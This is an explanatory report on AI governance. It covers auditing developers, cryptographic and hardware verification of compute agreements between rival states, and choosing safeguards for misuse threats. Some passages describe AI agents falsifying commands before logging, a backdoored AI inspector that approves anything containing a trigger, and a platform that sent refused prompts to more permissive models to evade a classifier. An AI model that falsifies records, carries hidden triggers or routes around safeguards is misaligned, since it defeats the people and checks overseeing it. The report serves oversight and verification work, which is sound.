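Auditors rely on employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he was told he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, and was given no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his reply that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Wang says the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, and that she had once needed that access for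 work.

OpenAI denies punishing anyone for raising concerns. It says all three broke its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says it strongly agrees with the recommendations in their letter to its safety leadership, including continued work with outside researchers. It is unclear from the public evidence who is right.

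The dismissals could make audits harder in either case. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to say little to an evaluator. OpenAI's terms with Apollo add to the problem. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

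A company has legitimate secrets and needs some way to stop staff from giving them away. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, in which employees could speak freely to evaluators bound to confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues also suggest protected channels for whistleblowers and rewards for those who report hidden computing. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they suggest that the auditor assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

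### Where cryptography helps an auditor

An auditor who has tested a model needs to know that customers are using the same one. If the service runs in an enclave, attestation can show this, provided that the auditor recorded hashes of the filter and the developer's instructions to the model as well as the weights.

Without special hardware, an auditor can use statistics to partly check whether the public service runs the tested model. Suppose the tested model answers a certain question with "yes" 60% of the time, and the auditor asks the public service the same question 400 times. Chance alone would typically move the result by about 2.5 percentage points, so a result of 50% would be strong evidence of a different model or different settings. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind at level 2. The auditor should use ordinary customer accounts, because otherwise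 the developer could send the auditor's questions to the approved model and everyone else's to another.

Cryptography can also protect records. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. If an auditor keeps a copy of the latest hash, the company cannot rewrite earlier entries without detection. Such a log would have helped METR's investigators rule out later deletions from the message board. But it would not have exposed the falsified commands in the transcripts, because the agents falsified them before the system recorded them.

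The same limit applies to a dishonest company, because a secret training run may leave no record. To find such a run, an auditor has to compare the company's logs with evidence that is harder for the company to control, such as electricity bills, chip deliveries and statements from its workers.

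## Verifying compliance between rival states

A government can in principle compel a developer to answer an auditor, but no court or government has that power over the United States and China when they check each other. Each may suspect an international agency of favouring the other side, and neither would rely on chips that the other had designed or held. Both have secrets to protect, including the weights of models that their armed forces use. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the American vice-president, JD Vance, as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause dangerous AI development, partly because China might not pause too.

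Suppose the United States and China agree to test every large model for its ability to help with weapons, and not to deploy a model that fails. A Chinese inspector in an American data centre could count the chips and read the power meter, but could not see which model the chips trained last month. Unlike uranium enrichment, a computation leaves no physical trace that an inspector could measure later.

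*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concluded that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

### Declaring chips and looking for hidden ones

Verification starts with declarations. Each state lists its large groups of AI chips and reports what it uses them for, if possible in a form that does not expose its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the rest of the job into four checks. The other state has to establish that:

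1. the chips really did the declared work;
2. the declared work obeys the agreed rules;
3. the declared chips did no large undeclared jobs as well;
4. no large group of undeclared chips exists.

A state that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 40% of hidden sites, the state will build a hidden site, and the whole system will have a 40% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues limit their plan to activities that use thousands of chips for months, so it may not cover a small team that fine-tunes a stolen model.

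*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies hidden sites as the most likely weak point. Sales records and company documents are the first place to look for them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden site.

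Satellites can search for data centres without the other state's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. An automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

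A steady load of 10 megawatts stands out in electricity records, but it could come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine as well as an AI data center. The inspecting state also needs the utility's cooperation to see the records.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a state disguises one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden groups of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 H100s could train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in about 17 days.

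Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards, with the search for secret data centres as a backup. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, whereas distributed training could let many small data centres work as one. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. That search would be difficult because millions of chips have already been sold and nobody has kept a central record of where they went.

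### How many checks are enough

Inspectors can check a random sample of the declared chips instead of examining every one. If a share *p* of the chips are noncompliant, the chance that *k* random checks miss all of them is (1 − *p*)^*k*. If 1% are noncompliant, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If 0.1% are, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. For a given share, the number of checks needed does not depend on the size of the fleet.

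But a forbidden training run needs a certain number of chips, regardless of the size of the fleet. A thousand chips are 1% of a fleet of 100,000 but only 0.01% of a fleet of ten million, where inspectors would need about 30,000 checks. A state with more chips therefore needs more inspections, even though fleet size does not appear in the formula.

All of this assumes that an inspector who picks a chip used in a violation can detect the violation from that chip, which requires the chip to keep a record of what it ran.

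### Replaying parts of the training

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed such a record for training runs. (Chinchilla is an earlier language model.) The scheme works as follows:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days, the chip's firmware pauses its work. It copies whatever part of a model's weights is in memory and stores a hash of the copy. The operator keeps the copy itself.
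2. The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, with the settings, the data in the order the model saw them, and complete sets of weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and either visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the operator has to identify the training run that produced those weights. At this stage it hands over only hashes of the transcript.
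5. The operator loads the real transcript onto a neutral cluster, a small group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the transcript matches the hashes, replays a few stretches of the training and compares the results with the saved weights. It can also test the finished model against the agreed rules. Only the verdict leaves the building.

The pauses must be random because an operator who knew when the next one was due could load a harmless model just beforehand. The neutral cluster is necessary because zero-knowledge proofs, which would let the operator prove its claims on its own machines, require too much computation for large training runs.

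Replaying a whole run would take as much computing as the original, so the cluster replays a sample. Suppose the transcript divides a run into 1,000 stretches and the cluster replays 30 of them, using 3% of the original computing. The chance of catching at least one forged stretch is 96% if the operator has forged 100, but only 26% if it has forged ten, perhaps to hide one dangerous set of data.

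Shavit also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. If a state with 100,000 H100s completed a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month, the run would occupy about 3,800 chips at full speed, or 3.8% of the state's total. If each chip saved a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those used in the run would have saved at least one during the month. A little over 60 random checks a month would then give a 90% chance of finding one of these chips. For a worldwide stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the same standard would require about 232,000 checks a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had for inspecting nuclear sites in 2021.

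The guarantee applies to runs that reach twice the agreed limit. A snapshot taken before a run passes the limit is not evidence of a violation, so a state that stopped just past the limit would probably escape detection. Negotiators could allow for this by setting the scheme's limit at half the intended one.

Two other problems are harder. The firmware cannot reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing such as climate models, so Shavit would at first exempt some chips, which the guarantee would not cover. Also, no known replay method provably exposes every forged transcript. Hardware noise makes repeated runs of the same training differ slightly, so the cluster has to accept a close match, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. Researchers have already fooled an early version of the method. A state might also spend more on a forgery than the training itself cost, which a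 company that only wanted credit for a model would not do.

Shavit's main defence against invented training histories is to have the chip store a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. The operator then cannot make up a history to fit a snapshot it had not seen when the hash was stored. This does not work when the data are generated during training, as in reinforcement learning.

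### Recording the traffic

Snapshots require trustworthy firmware on the inspected state's own chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes leaving those chips alone and recording everything that enters or leaves the data centre. A device on the cable hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspecting state, while the operator stores the data. The inspecting state later picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for replay. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues calculate that 3,200 such challenges have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported 0.1% of the records.

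Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied, because optical splitters, which are simple pieces of glass, give each side a copy of the light in the cable, and each can use it to check what the other's equipment does. The device also overwrites parts of the traffic where an operator could hide a message, such as the numbers that label a connection. This requires random numbers that neither side may choose alone, so each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its choice, and the device combines the two.

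This arrangement makes it difficult to send out the results of secret work, but the chips can still do that work. Some data could also still get out. Replays of a language model's answers are not perfectly exact, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A cluster of 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the replays exact would prevent most of this leakage. The design also assumes that guards can prevent any other connection, including radio. Nobody has yet tested the complete device, although Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

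### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer would, if fully built, cover all four checks on its own.

| Layer | How it works | What the inspecting state must trust | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips sign records of the models, data and code they ran | The chip's design, its factory, and its resistance to an owner with physical access | Some features are on sale, but versions that could withstand a state are probably years away |
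| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The taps, and the absence of any connection that avoids them | Perhaps months for simple taps, longer for taps on every link |
| Analogue sensors | Sensors for power use and similar signals show how much computing took place, and trusted chips replay samples of the declared work | The sensors, the trusted chips, and estimates of how much power honest work needs | After researchers solve several technical problems |
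| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | That enough people know of a violation and dare to report it | Soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | That staff cannot all lie convincingly | Soon |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted messages reveal violations | Its own agencies, whose findings other countries cannot easily check | Now |

Harack and colleagues expect devices outside the chip to take months and new features inside chips to take several years. Baker and colleagues add that flaws in the chips' own security could force states to replace millions of chips. Sensors and some taps can be added to existing chips, but they observe the computing less directly. As with an auditor's compute accounting, unexplained work could hide a training run. A state with a million chips could train the model in the earlier example eight times with 5% of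 a month's work.

The three layers based on people need no new technology, but they work only if many people know the secret. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 people for Gemini. If 300 people worked on a secret project and each had an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance of exposure that year would be 95%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people. A state can also choose loyal staff and watch them closely, so the 1% estimate is probably too high.

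Several layers together should catch more violations than a single layer would. If three layers each independently missed 30% of violations, fewer than 3% would get past all three. But the layers share some weaknesses. The first three deal with hidden chips mainly by tracking or locking chips as they leave the factory, so all three could miss a stockpile that a state built before the agreement.

### What could work soonest

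Scher and Thiergart estimated how long individual mechanisms would take to develop. Their figures date from late 2024 and assume strong political support.

| Mechanism | Estimated time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips and their owners | Under 1 year | Depends on finding chips already sold |
| Inspectors who count chips | Under 1 year | Needs access to data centres |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | Cannot separate AI data centres from others |
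| Joint monitoring of gates and fences | Under 2 years | Needs a permanent presence at each site |
| Location verification | 2–4 years | Fails if someone extracts a chip's key |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 years | Reveal interference but do not prevent it |
| Guarantee processor fitted beside existing chips | 1–2 years, plus about 1 for production | Both sides must trust the processor and its enclosure |

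The estimate for guarantee processors, which exist only as designs, now looks too optimistic. The mechanisms that could start within a year mostly rely on giving people access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often replace technology, so states that need an agreement quickly could reach one by accepting more intrusive inspections.

One mechanism they consider promising would give inspectors access to the building but not to the code. The inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a slow one to the outside. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, a group would send out about one megabyte of text a second, so capping the outside connection at ten megabytes a second would not interfere with a chatbot. But to train a model with 100 billion weights across several groups, each group would have to exchange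 about 200 gigabytes at every step. Each exchange would take more than five hours under the cap, and 10,000 steps would take over six years.

The cap would also block legitimate services that produce video. Distributed training weakens the cap further. If a new method reduced the data exchanged a hundredfold, transfers for the same 10,000 steps would take only 23 days.

### How a state could defeat the checks

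Random checks cover only the chips a state has declared. If the state keeps 10,000 others at a secret site, inspectors could examine every declared chip without discovering the hidden ones.

An operator could forge records even at a declared site. If it extracted a chip's signing key, as researchers have done with server processors, it could sign a false history for that chip. Physical inspection helps detect such tampering, because most attacks on a chip damage it in ways that are hard to hide. The operator also has to hand over the hashes of its records before it learns which records the inspectors will choose, or it could forge just those.

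Advance notice similarly weakens inspections. Suppose 1,000 of a state's 100,000 chips have altered firmware, and inspectors send a list of 300 serial numbers a week before they arrive. On average, only three of the 300 will be altered. The operator can restore the original firmware on those three or report them lost, which eliminates the 95% chance of detection. Inspectors should name the chips only when they arrive, and treat a missing chip as a possible violation.

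States also have to decide how much of the method to publish. Both sides can examine an open design for hidden flaws, but an evader can also look for flaws to exploit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which extends verification to limits on research, acknowledges that such work could guide evaders. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests for forged transcripts secret, as the IAEA does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

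### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The IAEA checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons. It compares a state's declared stocks with what its inspectors find, and uses cameras, seals and checks of building plans for hidden rooms. Its record supports using several layers of verification. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. It also relies on states to act on what it finds, mainly through the UN Security Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead, likewise supports independent checks by each of the two countries.

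Rivals have also inspected each other directly. Under the START treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. The host's staff accompany the inspectors throughout such inspections, an arrangement that would also suit a data centre.

Nuclear inspectors can plan their visits around breakout time, which is how long a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out that nobody can calculate an equivalent for AI, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly.

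The time available to respond to a violation will probably shrink as a pause in AI development goes on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause during which the supply of compute keeps growing. As it grows, a state that secretly resumes work catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. As a simpler example, suppose a secret project would take 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, the state's compute doubles every year, and its rival needs eight months to detect the project and respond. After about seven months of the pause, a new project would take less than eight months, so the rival would respond too late. Limits on chip production could slow this decline in response time.

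Warhead inspections face the same conflict between proof and secrecy. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead of the declared type, but the owner cannot reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical method for comparing two warheads. The inspector picks a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile, where a fake is unlikely. Each warhead then stands between a neutron source and detectors that count the neutrons passing through.

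Before the test, the owner secretly gives each detector a starting count. If 600 neutrons would pass through a genuine warhead at a certain point, the owner sets the detector at that point to 400, so it finishes at 1,000. A genuine warhead brings every detector to about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the design. If someone has removed material and 800 neutrons pass through, the detector finishes at 1,200.

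The owner could cheat by choosing starting counts that suit a fake. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at random which set goes behind which warhead. A set prepared for the fake gives the wrong total behind the reference, so each round has a 50% chance of exposing the cheat. Ten rounds would expose it 99.9% of the time. The method needs no hardness assumption and no computer that both sides trust. Researchers have tried it on metal cubes but not on real warheads.

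It would be difficult to verify that a state has given up an AI model the way inspectors verify that it has dismantled a warhead, because a state that deletes a model may have kept a copy. Inspectors can check that two model files match without reading them, but they do this by comparing hashes, which still relies on cryptography.

### An AI model as the inspector

States hesitate to let human inspectors near secret models partly because inspectors remember what they see. A fixed program can inspect a model without retaining anything, but it can run only the checks written in advance. In *AIs as Trusted Third Parties*, Schneier discusses a proposal to use an AI model as the go-between. For example, two parties may want to know which of their business plans is riskier, which no practical cryptographic protocol can judge. They could give both plans to a model they both trust, receive a one-word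 answer and then delete the model.

The model would work inside the neutral cluster, where it could read the other side's code and training data, investigate anything suspicious, and report only whether that side had complied. Baker and colleagues list AI auditors as an option for this reason, though they are unsure when such systems will be capable and reliable enough.

In March 2025, Schneier called the idea mostly science fiction. AI agents have since done part of the work in METR's investigation at OpenAI, but not reliably.

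The proposal's weak point is that both states have to trust the same model. Schneier suggests that each side test it in its own laboratory until satisfied. Tests may reveal that a model is error-prone or biased, but they are unlikely to reveal a hidden instruction. If whoever trained the model had taught it to approve anything containing a certain sequence of ten letters, a million random tests would have roughly a 1 in 140 million chance of finding that sequence, because there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ possibilities. The states could train the inspector together on data that both had examined, but each would have to verify that training run too. The inspected state could also use its own copy to search in private for files that the model wrongly approves. Even a reliable model with no hidden instructions would need to run on chips that neither side had tampered with.

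## Choosing a safeguard for a given threat

Whether a safeguard is enough depends on whom it has to stop and what else they could do. The research organisation RAND warns that no single safeguard can prevent someone from trying to develop weapons with AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. That is true of the threat as a whole, but one safeguard can be enough against a narrower threat under certain conditions.

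| Threat | What could be enough alone, and when | What to add otherwise | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novice using a public service | Filters and account checks, if the user gives up when refused and no open-weight model is as helpful | Credentials for risky subjects, screening of orders for laboratory materials | Banned users return under new names, or stolen access keys work for weeks |
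| A criminal group after the weights | Enclaves in a guarded building, if no single administrator can change who receives the key | Caps on outgoing data, staff vetting | The key service approves an unlisted machine, or large transfers have no explanation |
| A state buying chips through middlemen | A complete chip register with surprise counts, if host countries admit inspectors | Location verification, checks on who rents chips, rewards for informants | Chips stop responding, counts fall short of deliveries, or the smugglers' price premium shrinks |
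| Anyone running a downloaded model | Nothing after publication. Before it, a decision not to publish, if nobody else publishes an equal model | Screening of DNA orders, faster software repairs, checks on large cloud orders | Altered copies do better at dangerous tasks than the release tests predicted |
| The holder misusing the model | Split control of the keys, if the holder has no other copy and does not control the chips | Auditors, courts, protection for whistleblowers | Filters have unexplained exceptions, or auditors lose access |
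| Two rival states under an agreement | Inspectors at every large site who can have the chips switched off, if hidden stocks are small | Network taps, power sensors, intelligence | Chips go missing when inspectors name them, or power use exceeds the declared work |

### A novice using a public service

The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all monitor accounts and vet users who want access to advanced abilities. How good these checks need to be depends on how much a novice could achieve without them. In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), but the test didn't measure how well the model could help a beginner do laboratory work.

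*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 randomly chosen participants could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone on tasks that together modelled how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They had a stocked laboratory and safety training but no protocols, and had to work out which materials they needed.

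Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the cell-growing task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

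The trial tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones are now on sale. So few participants finished that, if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary by Homeland Security News Wire. This makes the trial less reassuring, because developers can correct a model's advice much faster than novices can acquire practical skill.

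AI helps novices far more with planning. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus. The institute also says that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. This is more worrying than the trial's result, but it does not show how many would have succeeded without AI.

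A developer therefore can't count on the difficulty of laboratory work to make up for a weak filter. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial about every six months and says companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they are urgently needed.

Filters work best against people who give up easily. If a filter stops nine attempts in ten, a single attempt has a 10% chance of success, but trying once from each of ten fresh accounts raises the chance to 65%. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* reports that the request came through an intermediary platform that evaded regional restrictions and sent refused prompts to more permissive models. Anthropic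 banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities.

Attackers can also steal a legitimate customer's access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A developer should measure how long it takes to stop such misuse, because a count of banned accounts includes only the misuse that someone noticed.

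### A criminal group after the weights

The same criminals' attacks show how quickly a defender has to react. Anthropic suspects they belong to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one attack they went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another they took more than a terabyte of data, about the size of a very large model's weights. If copying the weights took another two hours, a developer with similar weaknesses could lose them about five hours after the first break-in, so reviewing the logs once a day would be too slow.

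Enclaves reduce this risk as long as the thief cannot use a compromised administrator account to change which machines receive the key. The developer should require a second person, using a separate account, to approve any such change. The developer also needs to protect the enclaves from physical attacks.

These measures would not be enough against a state, and if the reported assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic are right, the two companies may not even meet the standard for stopping criminals. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked enclaves for weights and code fourth among security priorities. They ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for storing weights eighth, but engineers still have to design and build it.

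### A state buying chips through middlemen

Koopmanschap and Barten consider it technically possible to control all new chips by tracking each one from the factory to a monitored data centre, refusing transfers anywhere else, and halting production that inspectors cannot track. This would work because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips and only three make the fast memory they need. Their assessment leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which are the main ones in practice. The approach also depends on licensing policy, since a state does not need middlemen if the exporting government approves its orders.

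Existing export controls fall well short of such a system. Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million in Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025 by falsifying shipping papers. At $30,000 each, that would be about 5,300 chips, enough to train a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in about a month at the speed assumed earlier.

Enforcers can check market prices as well as their own records for signs of problems. If the price premium on smuggled servers shrinks while demand and licensing policy stay the same, smuggling has probably become easier.

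### Anyone running a downloaded model

Fine-tuning can remove a published model's safeguards, within minutes according to research that Gomes cites, so the main decision is whether to publish the model. A developer can justify publishing if the model adds little to what people can already download, but how much it adds is hard to measure.

Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a small trial described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Beam or Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and an expert scored their written protocols. One person in the Kimi group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. Without that person, Kimi K3 would have looked almost useless. A trial this small is very weak evidence of which model is more dangerous. It also had no laboratory stage, so nobody knows whether the protocols would have worked.

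Once a model is published, defenders have to rely on obstacles outside it. For biological weapons, these include DNA suppliers checking their orders, and the United States has recently imposed new rules on such orders, according to Homeland Security News Wire. For cyberattacks, defenders can fix software before attackers exploit it. Neither measure depends on which model the attacker uses, so both also help when a filter on a public service fails.

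### The holder misusing the model

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that existing proposals for chip controls focus on people who should not have the chip. Most of these controls were not designed to prevent misuse by a lawful holder, who has the chips, the staff and usually the power to change the rules.

Split control could stop such a holder. The weights would stay encrypted, and an enclave would run them only with a filter that several organisations had approved. This would be enough if the holder had no unencrypted copy and could not tamper with the chips. It would be very hard to prove that the company that trained the model had kept no unencrypted copy.

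The organisations holding the keys also have to be independent of each other. If five of nine key-holders must agree and each has an independent 10% chance of agreeing to misuse, the chance that at least five agree is about 0.09%. If four of the nine follow the same government's orders, and that government also has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance rises to about 4%.

Nobody has built such a system for a leading model, so for now restraining a holder depends on institutions. A regulator and an auditor can restrain a company if the law gives them access and the company cannot choose a more lenient auditor. If the holder is a government, citizens have to rely on independent courts, legislators and employees willing to report abuse. In both cases the warning signs come early, such as a holder exempting one department from the filter without explanation or refusing an auditor records it used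 to provide.

### Two rival states under an agreement

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could prevent violations at declared sites with methods that mostly exist already. Every chip would be in a monitored building, and the operator would switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not identify. Confirming that a data centre has no power is much easier than confirming what it is computing, so two states could verify a halt sooner than an agreement that allowed some AI training and banned the rest.

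Hidden chips are the weak point of their plan, and they get harder to find as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halves every year, a project that needs 40,000 chips today will need only 10,000 in two years, about the smallest number that satellites can reliably find. An agreement that relies on satellites should therefore set a date for reviewing its thresholds.

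### Which hardware is ready

Ansari rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. Some received different ratings for basic and stronger versions.

| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, refusal of service by cloud companies, export controls, physical inspection |
| Basic version deployable, stronger version near-term | Recognition of AI workloads, power monitoring, chip registry, controls on chipmaking equipment |
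| Deployable as a reporting duty, needs research if chips are to enforce it | Compute licensing |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers |
| Basic version near-term, stronger version needs research | Location verification, attestation tied to licences |
| Near-term outside the chip, speculative inside it | Limits on connections between chips |
| Needs research | Operation counters on chips, enclave attestation of AI workloads, proof of training, records signed by a guarantee processor, embedded off-switches |
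| Needs research, and politically speculative | Remote disabling |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties sign |

"Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. Four of the six core mechanisms in his design for verifying a treaty need research: operation counters, proof of training, guarantee processors and off-switches. The other two, physical inspection and supply-chain controls, are already usable. States could start with them, but would have to accept intrusive visits and less certainty.

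Later work justifies raising some of the ratings. The American rule of November 2026 in effect requires identity checks on cloud customers at many foreign data centres, so these checks are no longer just near-term. Basic location verification is also in use, since Nvidia's software already checks the location of more than 100,000 chips. Enclaves can now cover many chips at once, which removes one of Ansari's reasons for rating them low, but they still can't protect a large training run or withstand a physical attack.

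Proof of training is the most developed. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records a compact fingerprint of the weights at every training step and links the records with hashes and signatures. It then replays a few randomly chosen steps to check that the declared data and program produce the recorded weights. In a test on a model with two billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. If that held for a $100 million run, the extra time would cost up to $19 million. Like the replays Shavit proposed, the check could easily miss a trainer who falsified only a few steps.

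The fast version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or copy a disguised program that signs the records on the trainer's own machine. That may be reasonable for a public ranking of research models, which Liu and Sharma also built, but a state would try hard to break the program. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses a zero-knowledge proof instead. It reports certifying a much larger model in less time than earlier systems needed for a single step of a small one. Its benchmarks used synthetic inputs, so they measure speed, not whether it can certify a real frontier training run. Because working prototypes exist, proof of training now fits Ansari's near-term category for small models and cooperative developers, but not for rival states.

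Researchers have also begun to study disguised workloads, which Ansari named as a gap. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by Nvidia H200 chips, some of which were training a model while declared to be serving one. Such recordings make it possible to test the classifiers against cheating, but data from one type of chip are not enough to justify a higher rating. Guarantee processors and off-switches are still only designs.

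Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough for states to impose such controls until between 2032 and 2036. Guarantee processors would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, so they could arrive up to two years too late or with a few years to spare.

### What combining safeguards buys

If three layers each miss one attempt in ten and their failures are independent, one attempt in a thousand gets past all three. If they all fail because of the same flaw, such as a key stolen from the company that made all the chips, one attempt in ten still gets through.

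Most real combinations fall in between. If a shared flaw causes a fifth of each layer's misses, about 2% of attempts get past all three layers, twenty times as many as if the layers were fully independent. Adding a fourth layer that also misses one attempt in ten would cut that figure to 0.2% if the new layer lacks the flaw, but would barely change it otherwise. Anyone considering another layer should therefore first find out what the existing layers have in common.

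Several safeguards share dependencies that are easy to overlook:

- Location verification, attestation and most designs for chip licences all rely on digital signatures. Someone who could forge the signatures could defeat all three at once.
- An audit relies on the developer's logs, and even a tamper-evident log can contain entries that were false from the start.
- Cryptography relies on honest hardware. A chip with a hidden weakness can leak a key or generate predictable random numbers, and the encryption will look normal from outside.
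- Most advanced chips come from the same manufacturer. An AI chip and the guarantee processor meant to supervise it could both contain a weakness planted at the factory.

Designers can reduce these overlaps. *Confidential Computing or Cryptographic Computing?* describes how the messaging service Signal helps users recover secret keys. Signal combines different kinds of enclave on three clouds with secure multi-party computation, so a flaw in one company's chips cannot by itself expose a user's key. This is practical because key recovery is a small computation, whereas a large model would run far too slowly under the same protection.

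For agreements between rival states, Baker and colleagues combine chip features, external devices and human sources, which they call "largely independent" layers. A bribed engineer and a broken signature scheme, for example, are unrelated failures. However, they expect states to be able to circumvent both the chip features and the external devices until research has progressed much further, so for now an agreement would rely mainly on human sources.

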